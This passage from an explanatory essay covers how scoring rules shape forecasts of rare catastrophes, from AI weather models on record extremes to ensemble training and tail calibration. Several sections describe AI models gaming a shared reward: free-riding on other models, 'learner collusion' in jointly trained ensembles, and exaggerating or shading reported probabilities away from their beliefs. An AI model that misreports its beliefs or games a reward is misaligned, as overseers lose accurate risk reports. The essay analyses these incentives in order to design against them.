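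Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied this problem in systems that correct the weather forecasts of physics-based models. In a simple version, the correction moves each member according to the ensemble's average, so every corrected member depends on all the others. Roberts calculated which correction to already reliable forecasts would minimise the fair CRPS. With three members, this correction made the spread 2.4 times as large as the typical error, though the two should be equal. The ratio was 1.24 with ten members and 1.02 with 100. Minimising the standard CRPS kept the ratio at 1 but made the members vary too little overall. Three-member ensembles had 69% of the correct variance, and ten-member ensembles had 90%.

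Roberts then trained neural networks to correct ECMWF's forecasts of weekly temperature, using data from 1959 to 2017. One network let ensemble members exchange information. Its spread was about 20% too high when it trained with nine members, and 2.8 times the error when it trained with three, but its scores still looked good. After Roberts removed differences in average climate, the nine-member forecasts seemed significantly better than the uncorrected ones from the second week on. When Roberts applied the same network to 100 members, its forecasts seemed slightly worse than the uncorrected ones.

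A second network processed each member separately, combining information across lead times instead of across members. It gave nearly the same results whether it trained with three members or nine, and the spread of its forecasts matched their errors. Most of its benefit came from correcting average temperatures, so it was more reliable than the first network but not much more informative.

For rare outcomes, too much spread causes too many false alarms, so this failure is the opposite of the one fair scores were meant to fix. The same failure would also affect an ensemble of language models that read one another's scenarios before answering. Ferro shows that no useful score is fair for every kind of dependence. A corrected Brier score works for members with a known, constant correlation, but an overseer can't estimate that correlation from the ensemble being scored without making the score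 unfair again.

### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting is the best available test of whether training on average performance harms forecasts of extremes, because it has millions of outcomes. The first large study suggested that it does. In August 2025, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reported that a conventional model still did better than AI on records. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than any seen at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751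 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same event at neighbouring places.

The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather in 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. They also tended to miss the same events, so averaging them would not have recovered many of the missing records.

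Two later studies argue that this comparison was unfair to the AI models. Part of their argument is that models trained on squared error, such as GraphCast, learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 2% chance of 45°C and a 98% chance of 30°C, the best forecast under squared error is 30.3°C. HRES instead simulates one way the weather could develop, and sometimes that will be the 45°C day. Comparing the models only on days when a record occurred therefore favours whichever model predicts extremes more often, because its false alarms on other days aren't counted. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

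Biegert, Allen and colleagues (June 2026) scored the same kinds of forecasts differently in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They used past forecasts and their outcomes to turn each single-number forecast into a probability distribution, then applied a version of the CRPS that counts only values beyond a chosen threshold. Days without an extreme stayed in the average, so false alarms counted. The data covered 2020, with about 20 million forecast-outcome pairs for each variable and lead time. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. For values above the historical 99th percentile, Fuxi was the best model in 28.2% of cases, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%.

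This score measures how much information a forecast contains, not whether the forecast is usable as it stands. Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same data they scored, which removed each model's systematic errors. In parallel work on 2022, in which all the models started from the same data, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

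*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) provided a more direct test. It compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. The AI ensembles came from WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS.

| Forecasts of record heat | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | ECMWF ensemble |
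|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, three days ahead | 24% | 21% | – |
| Records hotter than every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 39–45% |
| Records observed per record forecast, three days ahead | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 1.48 |

The ranges in the second row cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The AI ensembles had 64 and 56 members and ECMWF's had 50, a difference too small to explain the gap. Statistical correction of the ECMWF ensemble reduced the share of records it missed to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

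These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. That estimate and ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, share only 317,268 records, though one contains 795,818 and the other 622,799. When checked against ERA5, the two AI systems no longer consistently beat ECMWF's forecasts, which had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems again did better, by 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% half a day later. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member predicted.

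The best AI ensembles now forecast heat records better than the physics-based ensemble does, but the evidence covers only one year and one variable, and it is thinner for wind and storms. *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026) found that both AI and physics-based systems were weakest on extreme wind. Even on heatwaves, three leading systems with temperature errors of about 1°C a day ahead never reached 0.5 on an index that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. Records are also easier to forecast than a catastrophe with a 2% chance, because the state of the atmosphere may already make a record likely a few days beforehand.

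### Muted forecasts and missing data

Zhang and colleagues attribute the AI models' mistakes to scarce data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares the limit of the 1979–2017 training data to an "implicit ceiling". The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists adding simulated extremes to that data among the remedies. The other explanation is the loss function. A model trained on squared error would forecast record events as too mild even with unlimited data, because it predicts an average of possible outcomes, which is always milder than the worst of them.

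The re-scoring by Biegert and colleagues helps separate these explanations because it changes neither the models nor their training. The forecasts already contained information about records, so the models had learned something about extremes, but the numbers they output understated it. Much of the failure was therefore in reporting, in the sense used earlier for forecasters. GenCast provides similar evidence. Wessel and colleagues found that a version trained only on ERA5, which was also the main training source for the earlier AI models, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on ERA5's records in 2020. But GenCast differs from those models in design as well as in its training objective, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

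Scarce data may still account for part of the problem. Errors that grow with the size of the record fit both explanations. Zhang and colleagues also compared cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. This comparison avoids the forecaster's dilemma, and HRES still performed better. Wessel and colleagues don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. They point to a more direct test, which is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets.

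The two causes need different remedies. A fair score makes r = p the best answer, but the model still has to learn p, and changing the score doesn't add examples of an event that never occurred. Adding examples won't help a ten-member ensemble trained on the ordinary Brier score, because it gets its best expected score by leaving out a 2% event, even if the model has learned the event's probability accurately.

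### Leaving the work to another member

AIFS-CRPS draws all its members from one network, so whatever the network learns about storms is available to every member. In an ensemble of separate models, each model has to learn about a catastrophe on its own, and a joint reward can lead one model to rely on another to have learned it.

Suppose two models share a reward. If either learns about the catastrophe, both gain V, but a model that learns loses k, which is less than V. There is an equilibrium in which exactly one model learns. That model would be worse off by V − k if it stopped, and the other would lose k by learning too, with no gain because both already receive V.

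There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each model learns with some probability x. Learning brings V − k for certain, and not learning brings V with probability x. Neither choice is better when x = 1 − k/V, so the chance that nobody learns is

(k/V)².

If the penalty for learning (k) is half the gain (V), there is a 25% chance that neither of two models learns, although a model on its own would always learn. The chance that no model learns rises with the number of models, N. It equals (k/V) raised to the power N/(N − 1), which for the same k and V is 35% for three models and 46% for ten.

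Separate models in training will probably drift toward the equilibrium in which only one learns. If one becomes slightly more likely to learn, the other gains less from learning, so the gap between them widens. Identical copies that can't take on different roles can't diverge this way, so the mixed equilibrium describes them better. Rewarding each model only for its marginal contribution doesn't change the result, because duplicate knowledge still adds nothing.

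The calculation assumes that one informed model can bring the pooled forecast to the right probability, which requires it to compensate for the other model's report. If both models report honestly with equal weights, the first to learn adds 75% of V and the second adds the other 25%. Both then learn if k is below a quarter of V, exactly one learns if k is between a quarter and three-quarters of V, and neither learns if k is higher. Free-riding therefore matters most when k is fairly large relative to V, as it usually is for knowledge of catastrophes under the Brier score.

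If only one model learns about the danger, the ensemble may be more efficient, since the others can learn something else. But it is also fragile, because if the overseer replaces that model or gives it less weight, the remaining models have learned nothing about the danger.

### What jointly trained networks did

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* tested joint training on ordinary machine-learning tasks. The researchers trained ensembles of three to ten networks on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They trained the networks either separately, each on its own loss, or jointly, on the loss of their combined prediction. The test measured the combined prediction in both cases, which should have favoured joint training. But separate training was more accurate with all eight network designs, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Ensembles of five ResNet-18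 networks reached 68.1% accuracy with separate training and 62.7% with joint training.

The explanation uses the same identity that justified averaging earlier, in which the ensemble's squared error equals its members' average error minus their disagreement. Joint training can therefore lower the loss by increasing disagreement, and the easiest way to do that is to shift members' answers in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel. The researchers call this *learner collusion*, although it requires no intention or communication.

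The paper tests for this effect on four tasks that involve predicting a number. Under joint training, disagreement among the networks rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. About half of it came from constant shifts, with some networks always too high and others always too low. Removing a few networks at random after training hurt jointly trained ensembles much more than separately trained ones. In tests on image classification, joint training also produced a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data. The paper cites several earlier and concurrent studies that also got worse results from joint training.

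One of the earlier studies found that some members of jointly trained ensembles performed far better than others. This gap could be a sign of free-riding, but the collusion paper treats it as a symptom of collusion. Neither explanation is backed by a direct test of what each network had learned, and none of these experiments involved rare events.

Scoring only the average could also lead overseers to miss a lone warning. Suppose ten models all have evidence of a 2% risk and train on the Brier score of their average forecast. They get the same score whether all ten report 2% or one reports 20% and the other nine report zero. In the second case, an overseer who saw the individual reports might reasonably dismiss the 20% as an error, and one who switched to the median would get a forecast of zero.

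Putting some weight on each model's own score breaks this tie. If β is the weight on the joint score and 1 − β the weight on the average individual score, the total loss equals the ensemble's loss plus (1 − β) times the disagreement. When the models have the same evidence and β is below 1, the best answer is for all ten to report 2%. In the experiments, collusion typically appeared only as β approached 1, so a modest weight on individual scores may prevent most of it.

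## Rewards that keep a forecaster attending to rare outcomes

Even when training doesn't use a consensus forecast, the ordinary Brier score rewards forecasters very little for knowing about a catastrophe. Developers who want models to attend to rare outcomes can change the score, the form of the answer or how they use the forecasts. Grading forecasters only on the disasters that happened, however, makes forecasts worse.

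### Judging only the disasters

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Developers could select models the same way, by collecting past catastrophes and rewarding the model that assigned them the highest probabilities.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions end in disaster. A skilled forecaster gives 50% on 20 questions, ten of which end in disaster, and 1% on the other 980, ten of which also do. An alarmist gives 100% on every question. On the 20 disasters alone, the alarmist has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the skilled forecaster scores 0.615. On all 1,000 questions, the alarmist scores 0.98 and the skilled forecaster 0.015.

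This is the forecaster's dilemma, which also complicated the comparison of weather models on record-breaking days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated observations. One forecaster reported the average of the distribution behind each observation. An "extremist" reported that average plus 2.5, a very large error on that scale. The extremist's mean squared error was ten times as high overall (6.96 against 0.67), but lower on the largest 5% of observations (1.61 against 2.12). The effect disappears when events are highly predictable, but catastrophes rarely are.

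The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best model overall had parameters and volatility that changed over time. But in the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or highest inflation, a simpler model with constant volatility scored better. Judged on those quarters alone, all four models even seemed to forecast inflation four quarters ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

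Forecasters can be judged this way in public. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people who had received no public warning. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues also cite Denrell and Fang's study of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, which found that those who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

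A milder version keeps every question but counts each catastrophe several times, for instance by repeating it in the training data. This multiplies the odds a model should report to get the best expected score. If each catastrophe counts ten times, a model that believes the chance is 2% should report about 17%.

An overseer can still examine warnings separately by grouping forecasts by the probability reported instead of by the outcome. For example, the overseer can check how often the event happened when a model reported a probability between 1% and 3%. This doesn't favour alarmists, because it includes the warnings that the event didn't follow.

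### Weights that don't depend on the outcome

Developers can emphasise extremes without rewarding false alarms if they fix the emphasis before the outcome is known. For quantities such as wind speed, the *threshold-weighted CRPS* does this. It multiplies the Brier score at each threshold x by a weight v(x) before adding up the results:

∫ v(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Suppose v(x) is 1 for floods above five metres and 0 below. If the river reaches only three metres, the score still penalizes a forecaster who gave a high probability to a six-metre flood. The score remains proper, but it ignores everything the forecast implies about floods below five metres. Adding the ordinary CRPS fixes this. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold-weighted score covering the top 5% of outcomes again ranked the extremist last, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the well-informed forecaster.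 On the US data, it again ranked the more flexible model first in most comparisons.

A yes-or-no question has no range of thresholds, so the equivalent is to give the whole question more weight, whatever the answer. If catastrophe questions counted 31 times, the Brier score would reward the tenfold warning in the running example about as much as the ordinary correction from 50% to 60%. In the effort condition f × V > k, V would be 31 times larger on those questions. This would also make training noisier. A single catastrophe that the model put at 2% would produce a loss of about 30, compared with at most 1 on an ordinary question, and could dominate a training step.

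Developers can also repair the score that counts disasters ten times by having the scoring program multiply the model's reported odds by ten before applying the lopsided Brier score. A model that believes the probability is 2% then does best by reporting 2%, because the program already inflates the odds. By the formulas, the tenfold warning is worth about five times as much as the ordinary correction under this score. The repair also halves the value of the ordinary correction, so a model with limited capacity would have less reason to learn about everyday questions.

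These scores increase the reward for knowing about extremes, but using them doesn't provide more evidence from the same outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that, with a limited sample, threshold-weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts.

### Training for calibrated extremes

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested how such changes affect trained models. Forecasts are *tail calibrated* if extremes occur as often as forecast and are as severe as forecast when they occur. Forecasts can be well calibrated overall without being tail calibrated.

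The study used three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. It trained statistical models to correct the output of the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble, using data from April 2019 to December 2020, and tested them on the following 15 months. Winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, counted as extreme. There were three kinds of model:

- a linear model that predicts the centre and width of a bell-shaped distribution;
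- a neural network that predicts the same two numbers;
- a generative network that produces 250 possible wind speeds.

The researchers trained each model on the CRPS alone, then trained versions with an extra term in the loss, either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The table shows the change relative to training on the CRPS alone, with positive numbers meaning improvement. The figures for the two kinds of network are averages over 100 training runs.

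| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

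The linear model started out well calibrated overall and badly calibrated in the tail, so its 187% loss in overall calibration was smaller in absolute terms than its gain in tail calibration. The weighted CRPS was still the better choice because it improved tail calibration by almost half in every model, with little loss elsewhere.

The 100 neural networks differed only in the randomness of training and had almost the same average CRPS, but some were reasonably calibrated for extreme winds while others were severely miscalibrated. Developers who choose a model by its average score therefore leave its tail forecasts partly to chance. Either added term made the networks much more alike, although it could slightly harm one that was already well calibrated.

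The improvement was mostly in calibration. The weighted CRPS measures both how well calibrated the forecasts were and how informative they were about extremes. Training with the weighted term improved that score by less than 0.5%, and the tail penalty made it slightly worse for every model. A calibration penalty gives a model no reason to do research, because it can be perfectly calibrated by giving the correct base rate every day, without distinguishing riskier days from safer ones. The penalty could correct a catastrophe forecaster's tendency to understate risks, but only a score that rewards accuracy on individual questions would give the model an incentive to find evidence.

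One variant brought back the forecaster's dilemma by penalizing errors about the severity of extremes only on days when an extreme happened. Wessel and colleagues explained in their 2025 preprint that models reduced this penalty by assigning more probability to wind speeds above the threshold, and greatly overpredicted extreme winds.

The researchers had too little data to study higher thresholds. At a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, the training set would contain about 2,000 extreme observations if no station had gaps in its data, and many of those would come from the same storms. Developers of AI forecasters have fewer than 2,000 resolved catastrophes to train on.

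### Several outcomes in one answer

Training a model to give several answers instead of one is another way to keep unlikely outcomes in view. A model trained to give one answer learns to give the most likely one, and sampling it repeatedly mostly produces the same answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to list three different answers in a single response, with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences.

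One task was medical diagnosis from a list of symptoms, where several diagnoses could count as correct. Three answers from the list-trained model contained more correct diagnoses than three samples from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence, and needed 63% fewer tokens. In a related comparison without confidences, 30 answers from the list-trained model included about eight different diagnoses, compared with four from the single-answer model. But the list-trained model's first choice was right only 43% of the time, instead of 55%.

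The model's confidences were less reliable on trivia questions from which the researchers had removed some necessary information. The correct answer was among the model's three answers less than 30% of the time, but its confidences in them tended to add up to 100%. That leaves no probability for any outcome the model doesn't list, including a catastrophe.

A 2% outcome would usually be omitted, because the reward favours likely answers. If the model states honest confidences, including an answer with probability p adds

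p − p(1 − p)/3

to the expected reward. That is 0.070 for a 10% outcome and 0.013 for a 2% catastrophe, so the best list contains the three likeliest outcomes. The catastrophe belongs on it only if at most two others are likelier. Puri and colleagues tried lists of up to five, which would help only where there are few ordinary outcomes. A bonus for rare answers could bring the catastrophe back, but would pay equally for an absurd one.

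Reserving a place on the list for a disaster would work better if the overseer names the disaster. If the model chooses the disaster and earns only a Brier score for its confidence, it does best by naming something impossible and giving it 0%. If the model also earns a reward when the event happens, it does best by naming something likely. If the overseer fixes the event, such as a failure of the national power grid, the model can do neither, and the Brier score again rewards an honest probability. But the overseer then gets forecasts only for dangers that somebody has already thought to ask about.

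### One forecast to score, another to act on

An overseer can still shrink a warning after making these changes. To keep the benefits of both, the overseer can separate the forecasts used for training from those used for decisions. Developers train each model on the score of its own report, then store the report with its evidence. Decision-makers use a different number, which the overseer calculates from all the reports and can shrink as much as the models' record justifies.

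In the running example, the model then earns the full value of its knowledge, although the pooled forecast is only 0.65%. A reader of the record sees one report ten times as high as the others and the document that led to it. The reader can take that report at face value, unlike the 7.4% that the model would learn to report if developers scored it on the pooled forecast or on its marginal contribution to that forecast. If the overseer later decides to trust the model more, they can recalculate the pool without retraining.

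The stored report is useful only if someone investigates it. Return to the model that misreads ordinary evidence on 3% of questions, so that only a quarter of its 2% warnings are right. Suppose a precaution costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units, which is why the ministry acts when the risk reaches 1%. After a warning, the best forecast is 0.65%, so the ministry should do nothing, at an expected loss of 0.65. If a reviewer could tell good warnings from bad, the ministry would take the precaution in a quarter of cases and accept a 0.2% risk in the rest. The expected cost would fall to

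0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40.

A perfect review is therefore worth up to a quarter of the precaution's cost, but an overseer who sees only the 0.65% figure has no reason to commission one.

Out of 10,000 questions, this model would give reviewers 397 warnings to check, and fewer than three would precede a catastrophe. Adding models increases the number of false alarms. If ten models each misread 3% of ordinary questions independently, at least one would raise a false alarm on 26% of them. Using only the highest report on each question would then send reviewers to about a quarter of all questions, mostly because of false alarms.

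Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 98 of every 100 events to which it gives a 2% chance will not happen. An overseer who replaces models because the events they warned about did not happen is penalizing warnings through selection, even though the training score does not penalize them. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge models by their scores over many questions and judge individual warnings by the evidence behind them.

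### Pools that favour high forecasts

An overseer who can't review every warning might prefer a pool that gives alarming forecasts more influence. Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, tested one on heatwaves. Their *power mean* raises each member's score to a power h, averages the results and takes the h-th root. Applied to the running example, it gives

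a = (wqʰ + (1 − w)cʰ)^(1/h).

With h = 1 this is the linear pool, and as h grows it approaches the highest forecast in the group.

The researchers built an AI weather model that produced 50 forecasts from slightly different inputs. They chose the value of h, the power mean's parameter, that best separated hot days from ordinary ones a week ahead. The best h was higher for hotter thresholds. On later data, the power mean beat the usual method at every threshold, and its advantage was larger for rarer heat.

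This result supports giving outliers extra influence when looking for extremes, but some of the improvement may have come from converting each member's temperature to a score separately, since the usual method averaged the temperatures first. The test also measured only whether hot days ranked above others, and a pool can rank days perfectly even when all its probabilities are far too high.

The table applies the formula to the running example with w = 1/4. The last column reverses the example, so the peers report 2% while the model has evidence for 0.2%. That column gives the pooled forecast when the model reports zero, which is the lowest the model can produce.

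| Exponent h | Pool if the model honestly reports 2% | Report needed to bring the pool to 2% | Lowest pool when peers report 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear pool) | 0.65% | 7.4% | 1.50% |
| 2 | 1.01% | 4.0% | 1.73% |
| 4 | 1.41% | 2.8% | 1.86% |
| Highest forecast | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With h = 2, an honest warning just reaches the ministry's threshold. When all four models report 0.2%, the pooled forecast stays at 0.2%, whereas a 5% floor would raise it to 5%. The ministry can therefore still tell a warning from ordinary agreement.

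If developers train on the pool's score, however, the model still has to exaggerate. With h = 2, its best report is 4.0%, twice its belief. The exaggeration is smaller than under the linear pool and shrinks as h rises. But a higher h also makes it harder for a model to correct a false alarm. In the limit, one member's false alarm sets the forecast regardless of the other models' evidence.

A power mean is also higher than the ordinary average whenever the members disagree. When the disagreement is only noise, training on the pool's score would teach models to report less than they believe, to offset the upward bias. Individual reports could then be too high or too low. A power mean is safer as a way to flag reports for someone to read, with each model still trained on its own score.

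### Events that never resolve

All these rewards depend on outcomes, so for a catastrophe that has never happened, a lower forecast always earns a higher reward in training. Giving such questions more weight makes this worse, because counting them 31 times makes the push toward zero 31 times as strong.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem with threshold-weighted scores. They drew samples of 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes, then compared a forecast that partly allowed for those extremes with one that gave them much too little probability. As the threshold rose, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the worse forecast. Once the threshold is above every observation in the sample, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast puts above it, and the forecast that puts less there scores better.

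A larger sample would not settle every question about extremes. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two forecasts can differ arbitrarily in the far tail and still have almost the same expected score. For example, suppose we combine two forecasts of the death toll from next year's worst epidemic, giving 99.9% of the weight to a correct forecast and 0.1% to one that makes enormous tolls far more likely. Compared with the correct forecast, the mixture changes the probability of exceeding any given toll by at most 0.1 percentage points and worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.000001. For high enough tolls, though, the second forecast accounts for nearly all of that probability. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) concludes that proper scores offer no advantage for deciding whether a forecast has the right tail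 behaviour.

The theorem is about the shape of a whole distribution beyond any fixed level. A proper score still works for a single yes-or-no event, although the lack of outcomes to score makes it difficult to use.

Developers can get more outcomes by asking about precursors, the events that would have to come before a catastrophe. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as the catastrophe. A 2% annual risk of catastrophe then implies near misses in 20% of years, and a 0.2% risk implies them in 2%. Telling the two estimates apart would take about ten resolved questions about near misses, compared with 106 about the catastrophe. Some of the near-miss questions will also resolve "yes", so a model that ignores the danger will eventually score worse.

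The gain depends on knowing the ratio of ten, which forecasters can't estimate from the data if the catastrophe has never happened. Many near misses without a catastrophe could mean that one is close or that the last safeguard is very good, so a model that forecasts near misses perfectly can still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe.

Splitting the catastrophe into steps has a similar problem. Suppose it requires two safeguards to fail in the same year, and each fails in 2% of years. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.04%. If a single cause, such as a power cut, disables both in 1% of years, the risk is at least 1%, which is 25 times as high. Separate questions about each safeguard have the same answers in both cases. To distinguish the cases, the overseer would have to ask about joint failures, which are rarer, or about the second safeguard in years when the first has failed,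 which is only one year in 50.

Smaller disasters of the same kind also provide outcomes, but extrapolating from them to larger ones requires an assumption about how quickly frequency falls with severity. One forecaster may assume that epidemics ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, and another that they are about a third as common. For an epidemic a thousand times deadlier than those on record, their estimates differ by a factor of about 32. Medium-sized epidemics can show which assumption fits better up to that size, but not whether the pattern continues beyond it.

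Developers can at least test whether a model's knowledge carries over from one kind of disaster to another. They could train it on industrial accidents, bank failures and disease outbreaks but not dam failures, then score its forecasts of dam failures. If it did badly, they would have good reason to distrust its forecasts of unprecedented events. Good forecasts would show only that it can transfer what it learned to a kind of disaster with a long historical record, which an unprecedented catastrophe doesn't have.
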